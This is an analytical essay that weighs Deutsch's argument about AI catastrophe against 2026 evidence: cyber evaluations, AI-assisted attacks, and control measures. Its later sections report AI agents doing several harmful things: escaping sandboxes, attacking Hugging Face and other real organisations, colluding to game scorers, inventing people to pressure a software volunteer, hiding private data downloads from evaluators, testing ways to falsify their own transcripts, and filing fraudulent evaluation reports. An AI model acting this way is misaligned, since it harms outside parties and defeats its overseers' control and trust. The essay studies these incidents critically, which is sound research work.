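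Many people have died of diseases that we already knew how to treat or prevent. HIV spread among people for decades before American doctors described AIDS in 1981. The disease had killed several million people by the time effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, but most of the roughly 40 million deaths came later, largely because the drugs were slow to reach poor countries. Smallpox is a more extreme case. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that vaccination worked, yet smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before a worldwide campaign eradicated it.

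Several pandemics were catastrophes by the definition used here. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, and scientists first isolated a human influenza virus 15 years later. So pathogens, which have no creativity, have repeatedly killed on a vast scale while creative people tried to stop them.

Deutsch could reply that a new virus carries new knowledge, since he thinks evolution creates knowledge in genes. If so, mass harm can come from knowledge that no person created. He could also point out that humanity has survived every plague. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a plague that killed everyone, and he thinks past plagues might have done so. However, a program confined to a few data centres could be much easier to stop than a virus, because people can switch off computers.

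Pandemics are also a poor guide to permanent loss of control, the other kind of catastrophe, where Deutsch's argument about dead ends is strongest. A plague can kill millions in a few months, but a system that held power over people would have to keep defeating their new ideas for as long as they had any. If it couldn't handle an unforeseen kind of problem, people would eventually find one. But they would still need the means to act on their idea, and the system could take those away long before it met a problem it couldn't solve.

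### Harm that uses what people already know

The discoveries behind Deutsch's uranium example also led to nuclear weapons, whose later history weakens his argument. The first bomb required physics that nobody in 1900 could have listed in advance, but later bombs required much less new knowledge, and launching one requires none. Once someone has created dangerous knowledge, people and machines that could never have created it can use it.

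Deutsch seems to accept part of this. He told Patel that accidents with nuclear weapons could not have destroyed civilization, and that even people who deliberately used every available means would leave survivors, who would resolve never to do it again. But he also said such an attack would cause "a vast amount of suffering", so his reassurance covers the end of civilization but not mass death with existing technology. Patel also raised an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks destroying things costs far less than building them and asked what happens when a new bomb costs $60,000. Deutsch answered with his history of growing safety and didn't address the cost.

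Computer security offers the best measurements of what AI systems can do with existing knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

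These results show that a model can carry out a long attack, but the target was easy. AISI had planted a route through the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

It then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with much stronger protection and no planted route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, failed every time.

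The models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned. This sounds much like conjecture and criticism, which Deutsch considers the mark of a person. Even if the models only recombined known facts about computers, as a critic could argue, that was enough to break into a network that experts had designed to resist attack.

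AISI attached many caveats to the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection was running, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. The network was small, had no real users and lacked one important protective feature, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also saw no evidence in it that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

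Attackers outside the laboratory have needed even less. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools did nothing ordinary ones couldn't, but that attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Such improvements would matter little if mass harm always required unforeseeable knowledge.

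Biology gives the sceptics better support. AISI finds that leading models now far exceed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but says that knowledge alone falls far short of the help PhD researchers give in a laboratory. A randomized trial of 153 people, published in February 2026, tested whether AI helps novices with practical biology. Of those with AI assistance, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

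The trial counts against the idea that a chatbot can turn anyone into a competent biologist, though less strongly than the headline suggests. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to about four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a rough calculation can't exclude a true benefit of about six percentage points, which would nearly double the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Its participants mostly failed at practical work, so the obstacle was probably manual skill and experience, which many people already have. The need for such skill is a barrier to mass harm, but it is different from the need for an unforeseeable idea.

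A system without hands might instead get skilled people to do things for it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study shows that a system can outdo expert humans at influencing people, even if it has no explanatory creativity in Deutsch's sense. That ability matters for gaining power. But the study doesn't show that AI can persuade people to help with an attack, which is a much bigger step than donating to a cause.

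### When a person supplies the aims

Even if catastrophe requires creativity, that offers no protection when the person using the AI tool is creative. Deutsch himself worries about bad actors. In the dialogue that Walker published, he said that they put civilization "in serious danger", and he told Patel that societies are mostly handling their internal and external enemies wrongly, though not badly enough to threaten human existence. Pinker connected this worry with AI tools in his example of a supervirus, but Deutsch did not.

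*Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer*, a 2025 essay on the blog Deep Dish influenced by Deutsch, distinguishes intelligence, agency and creativity, which people often confuse. Intelligence is the ability to solve a broad range of problems, agency is acting in pursuit of one's own goals, and creativity is meant in Deutsch's sense. A calculator solves problems without having goals, while an amoeba pursues goals with hardly any intelligence. The writer thinks ChatGPT is very intelligent but has neither agency nor creativity, and that current methods won't provide them.

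On this account, AI systems lack two things that make humans dangerous, but a malicious human has both. The essay accepts that AI could make one person's harmful plans 10 or 100 times more powerful, or perhaps make biological weapons much easier to develop. It calls such problems "mundane" only in comparison with a superintelligence that kills everyone. It predicts that they will fall short of extinction, but they could still be catastrophes in the sense used here.

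AI could increase the danger of catastrophe without creating new explanations or making more people want to cause one. Deutsch's guess about children implies that at most about 80 seriously dangerous people are alive today. If one in 1,000 of those 80 has the skill to cause mass death, the expected number of people with both the wish and the skill is 0.08. If AI tools raised that share to one in 50, the expected number would be 1.6. Both shares are invented for illustration.

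Misuse involves a person, so it doesn't show that an AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself. But it weakens Deutsch's comparison between AI tools and driverless cars, because people who misuse a tool look for whatever failures remain.

### Speed, copying and cost

Deutsch and Pinker think that the need for experiments would hold back any runaway growth in an AI's power. Pinker said that a system can't deduce how the world works and has to learn it at the speed the world allows, as doctors do when they run a randomized trial of a treatment. Deutsch agreed, saying that a machine would have to do science to improve its own hardware, and that the experiments would take time however fast it thought. He considers runaway growth one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario.

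They are probably right about hardware and medicine, but defenders face the same limit. Researchers designed a Covid vaccine in two days and then needed months of trials. An attacker who relies on established knowledge can skip that wait, so slow experiments may help them. In software, an experiment may take only seconds. At Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra formed and tested its hypotheses within a median run of 15.4 hours, and Engadget reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

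Deep Dish's writer has also come to doubt the experimental limit. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* quotes a discussion on the podcast Increments about whether an AGI would have much advantage over a person with a supercomputer. Vaden, one of the hosts, thought not. To learn why people sleep, for example, either could simulate theories quickly, but would then have to recruit participants and build apparatus. His co-host Ben Chugg replied that people do most of their creative thinking in their own heads, "at the speed of meat". Deep Dish's writer agreed with Chugg, and added that a machine that had read every book could think productively for a very long time before it needed to test anything.

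This changed the writer's position somewhat. In the follow-up essay, the writer still holds that language models won't become AGI, and that a real AGI would be a universal explainer whom people could reason with. But the writer now dislikes Deutsch's use of the word "creativity", because AI produces better art and music than most people do, and admits they have no proof that an AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath. The writer also supports precaution, which Deutsch opposes, and says they have moved slightly towards the "doomers". These concessions mostly concern AGI, but the point about fast thinking also applies to a tool that searches through known ideas.

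Running many copies of a system raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Real attempts are not independent, since one failure may alert the defenders and all the copies may get stuck at the same point, but the defenders still have to stop every attempt.

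Attempts have also become cheap. Help Net Security puts the median cost of a successful run at Zero Energy at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the slower GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, one run against each of 1,000 such networks would cost $168,000. A criminal would pay more, because this figure leaves out the cost of gaining initial access and hiding from the police. Still, a small group can now afford something like a large organization's capacity for attack.

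A model's owners can refuse dangerous requests or withdraw the model only while they control every copy. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it. AISI estimates that one such model trails the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, a narrower gap than it measured for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If the gap stays that size, by about spring 2027 anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Defenders would have to prepare in the months between.

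Defenders can copy things too, so a software company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines. They can also use the same models as attackers. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI's engineers used such models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform. But a fix still has to reach every machine. Haigh advises organizations to deal with weaknesses within hours and to disconnect old systems that they can't repair. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new and says the tools to protect the country already exist. The defenders at most risk are therefore short of the time and staff they need to apply known solutions.

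### Control and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest argument for calm, which doesn't depend on whether AI is creative. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organizations had to learn how to use them. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, which also depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. An AI system that could run a bank doesn't run one until somebody puts it in charge, and they expect people to demand evidence of reliability first.

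Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize control. Operators can monitor a system, restrict its access, require human approval for some actions and build in automatic shut-offs. These measures don't assume that the system has good aims. For misuse, they think that many of the best defences lie outside the model. A request to write an email often doesn't show whether the user is a fraudster, but an email provider can filter out messages that look like fraud. Because some harm will get through anyway, they want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover.

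The cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 offers some support for this view. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the department took its online services down as a precaution but kept paying pensions and benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the attackers had used AI but didn't say whether it had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. None of these attacks was close to catastrophic, and in the British case ordinary administrative back-up prevented the worst effects.

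Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations look less likely to hold than they did in 2025. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion study doesn't refute this, because people may be glad to have donated, but it makes the prediction harder to rely on. They also expected slow adoption to give defenders time, but that time helps less if attackers adopt AI faster than hospitals and government departments do. A criminal group doesn't need to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator.

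Resilience depends on having working systems to recover with. A government can keep paying pensions while engineers repair one department's website, but it would struggle if the banks, the power grid and the telephone network failed in the same week. Control has limits too. Logs, permissions and shut-offs work well against a system that makes random mistakes, but much less well against one that looks for gaps between these safeguards. A malicious user can direct a system to look for them. How far the danger extends beyond misuse depends on whether a system would do so unprompted.

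## Whether such systems pursue ends nobody gave them

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly looked for gaps in safeguards although no malicious user had asked them to. None of these cases was a catastrophe in the sense used here. Investigators have reported no deaths, and in each case people stopped the agents, or the runs ended, before the harm spread far. The cases are still relevant to the last step of the five-step argument, that systems that are not persons can have harmful aims.

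People had given each of these agents a task, so it matters how much of the behaviour came from the task. An agent might do the task by means its developers would have forbidden. It might pursue a stand-in for the task, such as a passing score, and neglect the task itself. Or it might pursue something that helps with neither the task nor the stand-in, which would be the clearest case of an end nobody gave it.

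### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to use one specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organization, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI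 did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents took some private data and many credentials from Hugging Face. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster before the company noticed on 19 July. OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

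Much of this began with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that agents can't break into 30–40% of the target programs through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that, before July, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

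Early accounts described an attempt to steal answers. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly a way to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, the agents were after a passing score, while the developers had set the exercises to measure hacking skill. Russell's factory similarly pursues output without regard for the state of the river.

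The agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because they expected the attack to help with cheating in general and were inclined to help "peers". One agent hesitated over running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left the board.

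The help that agents gave each other is the best candidate for an end that served neither the task nor the score. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the rest. These agents often had little to lose, which weakens the case for calling this altruism. Agents who recruited others for the experiments looked for ones with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. OpenAI had also trained agents to work together in certain settings, and a researcher there suggested that this explained the behaviour. If so, the agents were cooperating out of trained habit in a setting where developers had forbidden it.

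These conclusions need some caution. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the dates they investigated, and their remit did not include finding out how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

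### Anthropic's review and AISI's 122 runs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organization, and the other two affected one organization each. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the access.

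Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false, because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. The models therefore had a reason to think that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Three models were involved, and they behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. It obtained several hundred rows of that company's data.
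- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then talked itself into believing that it was not.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. That seems right for the beginning of each run, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it no longer held the false belief. In two of the runs, it did so on the grounds that a real company must somehow be part of the exercise.

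AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving the internet open and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

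AISI says that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. It is not sure when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world. Some task descriptions were also faulty and led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without leaving the intended scope. But agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

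All 19 actions came from a single evaluation, and AISI is auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. It is also restricting internet access in its hacking tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

### What emerged in the autumn

*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorized access in September. OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company had to weigh the model's leaps in ability against its unauthorized behaviour.

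OpenAI now publishes a list of such incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian report based on Fortune's coverage, counts 19 entries from January to 6 October, most of them from May or June. Four cases from June did not appear on the list until the autumn, and OpenAI had discovered three of them in August or September. In one, an agent paid for something it needed with a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, reasoning that the owner had probably abandoned the funds. In another, an agent that was asked for public information entered an organization's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data, and did not tell its evaluators. A third agent repeatedly bypassed controls on a government website until it had 24 years of data about hospital beds.

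In the remaining June case, OpenAI had told an agent not to use the internet, and it found a way to connect anyway. It kept improving the method after it had found another route to the answer, and even after it had finished the task. By then the connection was no longer a means to anything OpenAI had asked for. This is a single case reported second-hand, so it is weak evidence, but it comes closer than anything in the Hugging Face attack to a system pursuing an end nobody gave it.

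The Associated Press describes a July incident that did not involve a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges at least 80 incidents, including some that involved the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites (Inc. Russia, 2026). It also alleges that the company missed warnings before July (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces the same risks. Some reporting supports the second point. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies,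 and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. A number that large presumably includes many trivial ones.

### Three readings

There are at least three ways to understand these cases, and each predicts something different. Perhaps the agents had functional goals that no person holds, meaning they reliably steered towards outcomes nobody chose, whatever went on inside them. Perhaps they were defective tools, with a fault that training introduced and better training can remove. Or perhaps people configured the tests carelessly, and the agents did roughly what one should expect of software in such conditions.

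| Reading | Will incidents recur? | Will models differ in the same set-up? | What will fixes do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional goals | Yes, wherever a forbidden route helps an agent past an obstacle | Yes, with how capable and persistent they are | Closing one route sends agents to another |
| Defective tools | Yes, until developers correct the fault | Yes, with how developers trained them | Retraining removes the fault, and it stays removed in stronger models |
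| Careless configuration | Only where people repeat the mistake | Not much | A correct set-up ends the problem without retraining |

Careless configuration explains much of this behaviour. Anthropic misinformed its models, AISI left the internet open, and OpenAI ran its tests without the protections it gives to products. OpenAI later found that a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym less often, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software.

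But an unrestricted internet connection explains only how an agent got out, not why it invented people and used them to put pressure on a volunteer. The configuration reading also predicts that different models will behave much alike in the same set-up, and AISI's figures suggest otherwise. The unsanctioned actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the other five models' 44 runs combined. If the ten runs with unsanctioned actions had fallen at random among the 78 by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had at most one of them only about 2% of the time.

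That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort. The faulty task descriptions may also have been spread unevenly across models. Anthropic's own review, reported by the Associated Press, is harder to explain away. It found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers.

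There is direct evidence of a fault in training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the July model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent during the run, and that training had reinforced them. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents also became more frequent. In one example, an agent that had to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. According to Financiarul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested the same mechanism, arguing that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. In the hospital case, another AI model checking the agent's work did not consistently flag what the agent had done.

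This doesn't settle the choice between defective tools and functional goals, because a goal that training produces by accident is also a defect. The two readings differ on what happens after a repair. OpenAI made such a repair just before the attack, though not as a test. Agents had been using an unauthorized message board in May and June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. Engineers blocked a route the agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, which wiped the board. These repairs closed some holes but didn't change the agents' tendency to look for them. The engineers restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

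The agents also collected broadly useful resources, such as credentials and internet access, often for the group's future use. Instrumental convergence predicts this, although the usefulness of access is obvious without a theorem about random rewards. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name fits most of the cases, since a genie grants a wish by means the wisher would never have accepted.

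Overall, the evidence supports attributing limited functional goals to these agents. Careless people made the incidents possible, and training made some models much more likely to cause them. Once they had started, the agents tried other methods when people or circumstances blocked them, which is all that "goal-directed" means here. They mostly pursued a distorted version of what people had asked for. No investigator has found an agent with a settled final aim of its own, and the fifth step of the argument requires an aim whose pursuit would do enormous harm.

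### Agents that are not maximizers

The agents in these transcripts have little in common with a paperclip maximizer. A year earlier, Salib and Goldstein had argued that the classic case for AI risk relies on an extra assumption, that a powerful AI's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. In one version of Bostrom's story, a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips then converts the solar system into equipment for checking its count. Salib and Goldstein couldn't imagine a language model doing that, because such models learn mostly by imitating people.

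The July agents' behavior supports them on this point. Some agents walked away, and some argued about ethics. One proposed writing to the owner of a dataset, asked whether the others consented, and was refused on ethical grounds. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do any of this, or to hurt its chances for the sake of others. But the agents' fixation on the scorer looks like the drift that Salib and Goldstein feared from training that rewards models for verifiable answers.

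Salib and Goldstein's other argument doesn't depend on drift. Even an AI with fairly ordinary human goals might be a catastrophic risk, they write, because humans with such goals are a catastrophic risk to one another. People compete for scarce resources, and whether two parties cooperate or fight depends partly on what each expects the other to do. They expect the same to be true between humans and capable AIs. They propose starting by giving sufficiently capable systems some basic legal rights to make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits, so that peaceful dealing is more advantageous than violence.

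Deutsch would also give rights to AGIs, but because he thinks they would be persons. Salib and Goldstein's reason is strategic and would apply even to a system that could not create explanations. It isn't clear that their argument applies to the systems of 2026, since an agent that exists for a few days and stops when its budget runs out has little use for property. The argument suits longer-lived systems with lasting interests, which developers may or may not build.

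Salib has also argued that a rational AI might refuse to build a more powerful successor, since it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals. That is a good reason to doubt some accounts of runaway growth, but it is less reassuring about copies, which have little reason to doubt each other's aims. The agent that started the July message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to organize much of the cheating.

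### Do the failures yield to ordinary engineering?

The 2026 cases offer a way to test Deutsch's comparison between driverless cars and AI that is not AGI. If the comparison holds, developers should be able to find the failures, count them, fix them and see the rate fall and stay down.

Some of the evidence is encouraging, and the engineering behind it didn't require a theory of minds. In August 2026, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, AI agents that do safety research, mitigated all ten of their target failures. OpenAI found that its existing monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if the monitors had been on during those tests. It now requires such monitoring when it trains or tests its stronger models with tools, and it expects responders to pause the activity if they can't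 establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Anthropic says its newer models are less inclined to take destructive actions than Mythos 5.

A hundredfold reduction is also better than the "ten times fewer" that Deutsch mentions for cars, but the number of remaining cases depends on how many agents are running. If unprotected agents compromise infrastructure in 5% of runs, a hundredfold reduction lowers that to one run in 2,000, and a company that runs a million agents can still expect 500 cases.

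The trouble continued after OpenAI tightened its controls, which counts against the comparison with cars. On 6 October, a model whose job was to check other models' work tried to submit fraudulent reports of an evaluation's results. It is fair to reply that cars also kept crashing while engineers improved them, and that a few weeks is a short time. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra could also count as ordinary engineering, since carmakers delay and recall cars. But the repair in early July lasted about a day once the tests had restarted, and it failed for a reason that has no parallel in cars, since a car with a repaired brake doesn't look for another way to avoid stopping.

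The ten target failures don't face this difficulty, because somebody had already identified them and engineers are good at removing known faults. But the harm in July came through weaknesses nobody at OpenAI knew about, and AISI had not anticipated that its agents would try to deceive real people.

Cars also fail independently, so a carmaker can estimate next year's deaths from this year's. But in July, one agent's discovery changed the behaviour of hundreds of others within hours. A developer who had watched any one of those agents working alone would have badly underestimated what they did together.

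The number of incidents is uncertain. OpenAI took months to notice some of its June incidents, and some of the evaluators that should have caught them were also AI models. Its public list has 19 entries, while California alleges at least 80 incidents, though the two figures may cover different things. The July agents also researched ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained small tests of this. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but people rely on the same transcripts.

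Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI will give four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage, including attempts by models to hide unwanted behaviour. It can study only models and training periods agreed beforehand, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. Car regulators don't usually accept such terms. Without an independent count of failures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the failure rate is falling.

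## Whether the choice of definition changes any prediction

In the dialogue Walker published, Deutsch and Pinker briefly seemed to be arguing about a word. Pinker said he didn't think he committed murder when he shut down ChatGPT. Deutsch agreed, but said he didn't consider ChatGPT creative. Pinker thought it was pretty creative, although he wasn't ready to say it felt anything. Deutsch replied, "Well, this is a matter of how we use words," but Pinker thought it was "much more than words".

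Pinker's reason was a difference in his moral reactions, and it had little to do with creativity. If someone killed a human being, he said, he would be outraged and would want the killer punished. If someone dismantled a human-like robot, it might be a waste, but he wouldn't try that person for murder or lose any sleep over it. He conceded that he might be as callous as the people who denied personhood to slaves. He didn't believe he was, but he expected people to be having the same debate in 100 years. Deutsch suggested that an AGI might be taking part by then.

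Deutsch and Pinker would each switch off ChatGPT with a clear conscience, so whether its poem was creative makes no difference to their conduct. They might treat a robot that could create explanations differently. Deutsch writes in the Oxford Martin School text that depriving a running AGI of its computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment or slavery. Pinker would want to know whether anyone inside the robot was being hurt, which he thinks nobody can find out. Their disagreement can therefore be only about words in ChatGPT's case and still affect how they would treat the robot.

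### Banning the disputed words

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to tell verbal disputes from substantive ones. He counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what a word means. His main example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always facing him and keeping the trunk between them. One person says the man goes round the squirrel, because he passes to the north, east, south and west of it, and another says he doesn't, because he is never beside or behind it.

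Chalmers's method of elimination is to ban the disputed phrase and ask the parties to state their disagreement without it. In the squirrel dispute they can't, because both accept where the man walked and which way the squirrel faced. If one of them had claimed that the squirrel stayed still, they could have stated that disagreement without the phrase and settled it by looking.

Chalmers thinks words sometimes matter. A court has to decide whether an act falls under "murder", and calling something "torture" changes how people respond to it. "AGI" has mattered in this way too. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced an agreement under which some of Microsoft's rights could end once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI. The method also has an exception. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, banning it would leave people unable to state moral disagreements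 that were still real.

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with numbered versions, one for each definition. Here, "intelligent₁" can mean skilled at finding means to given ends, and "intelligent₂" can mean able to create explanations and revise one's own aims. Much of the dispute then disappears. Everyone can agree that a chess engine has some intelligence₁ and no intelligence₂. Bostrom's claim that intelligence₁ can serve almost any goal is compatible with Deutsch's claim that nobody can make an intelligent₂ being obedient. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Deutsch could accept that a company had built such a system and still deny that it was an AGI in his sense.

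Without the words "intelligence", "AGI" and "creative", the two sides still disagree about whether a program that can't guess why something is so, and correct the guess through criticism, will get stuck on a problem before it can do enormous harm. They also disagree about whether a program that can do this will give up a terrible aim when people argue with it, and about what people may do to such a program.

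Deutsch himself sometimes prefers to argue this way. He told Pinker that asking people for their probability of doom is pointless, because the answer only reveals something about their minds, but that it is reasonable to discuss "what will happen if somebody makes a computer that does so and so". That question describes the computer by what it does, so nobody has to decide first whether it is intelligent.

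Yudkowsky and Soares treat the word "understanding" similarly on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that ChatGPT does well on many tasks absent from its training, so asking whether it "really understands" starts to feel like quibbling over definitions. They think the practical question is what AIs can do now and will probably be able to do in the coming months and years. A follower of Deutsch could reply that the definition concerns future abilities, because a system that lacks some ingredient of understanding may stop improving. That is a fair reply, but it makes the definition a forecast, which people can check.

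A label changes no prediction when both sides expect the same behaviour from the same system. Deutsch told Sana that when he adds 357 to 753 in his head, he is doing something mindless. Someone else might call mental arithmetic an example of intelligence, but they would both expect him to reach 1,110. The label would matter if someone claimed that mindless processes can't add numbers above a million, because it would then imply a limit on what such processes can do. That claim would be false, since pocket calculators can add such numbers.

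### Six questions

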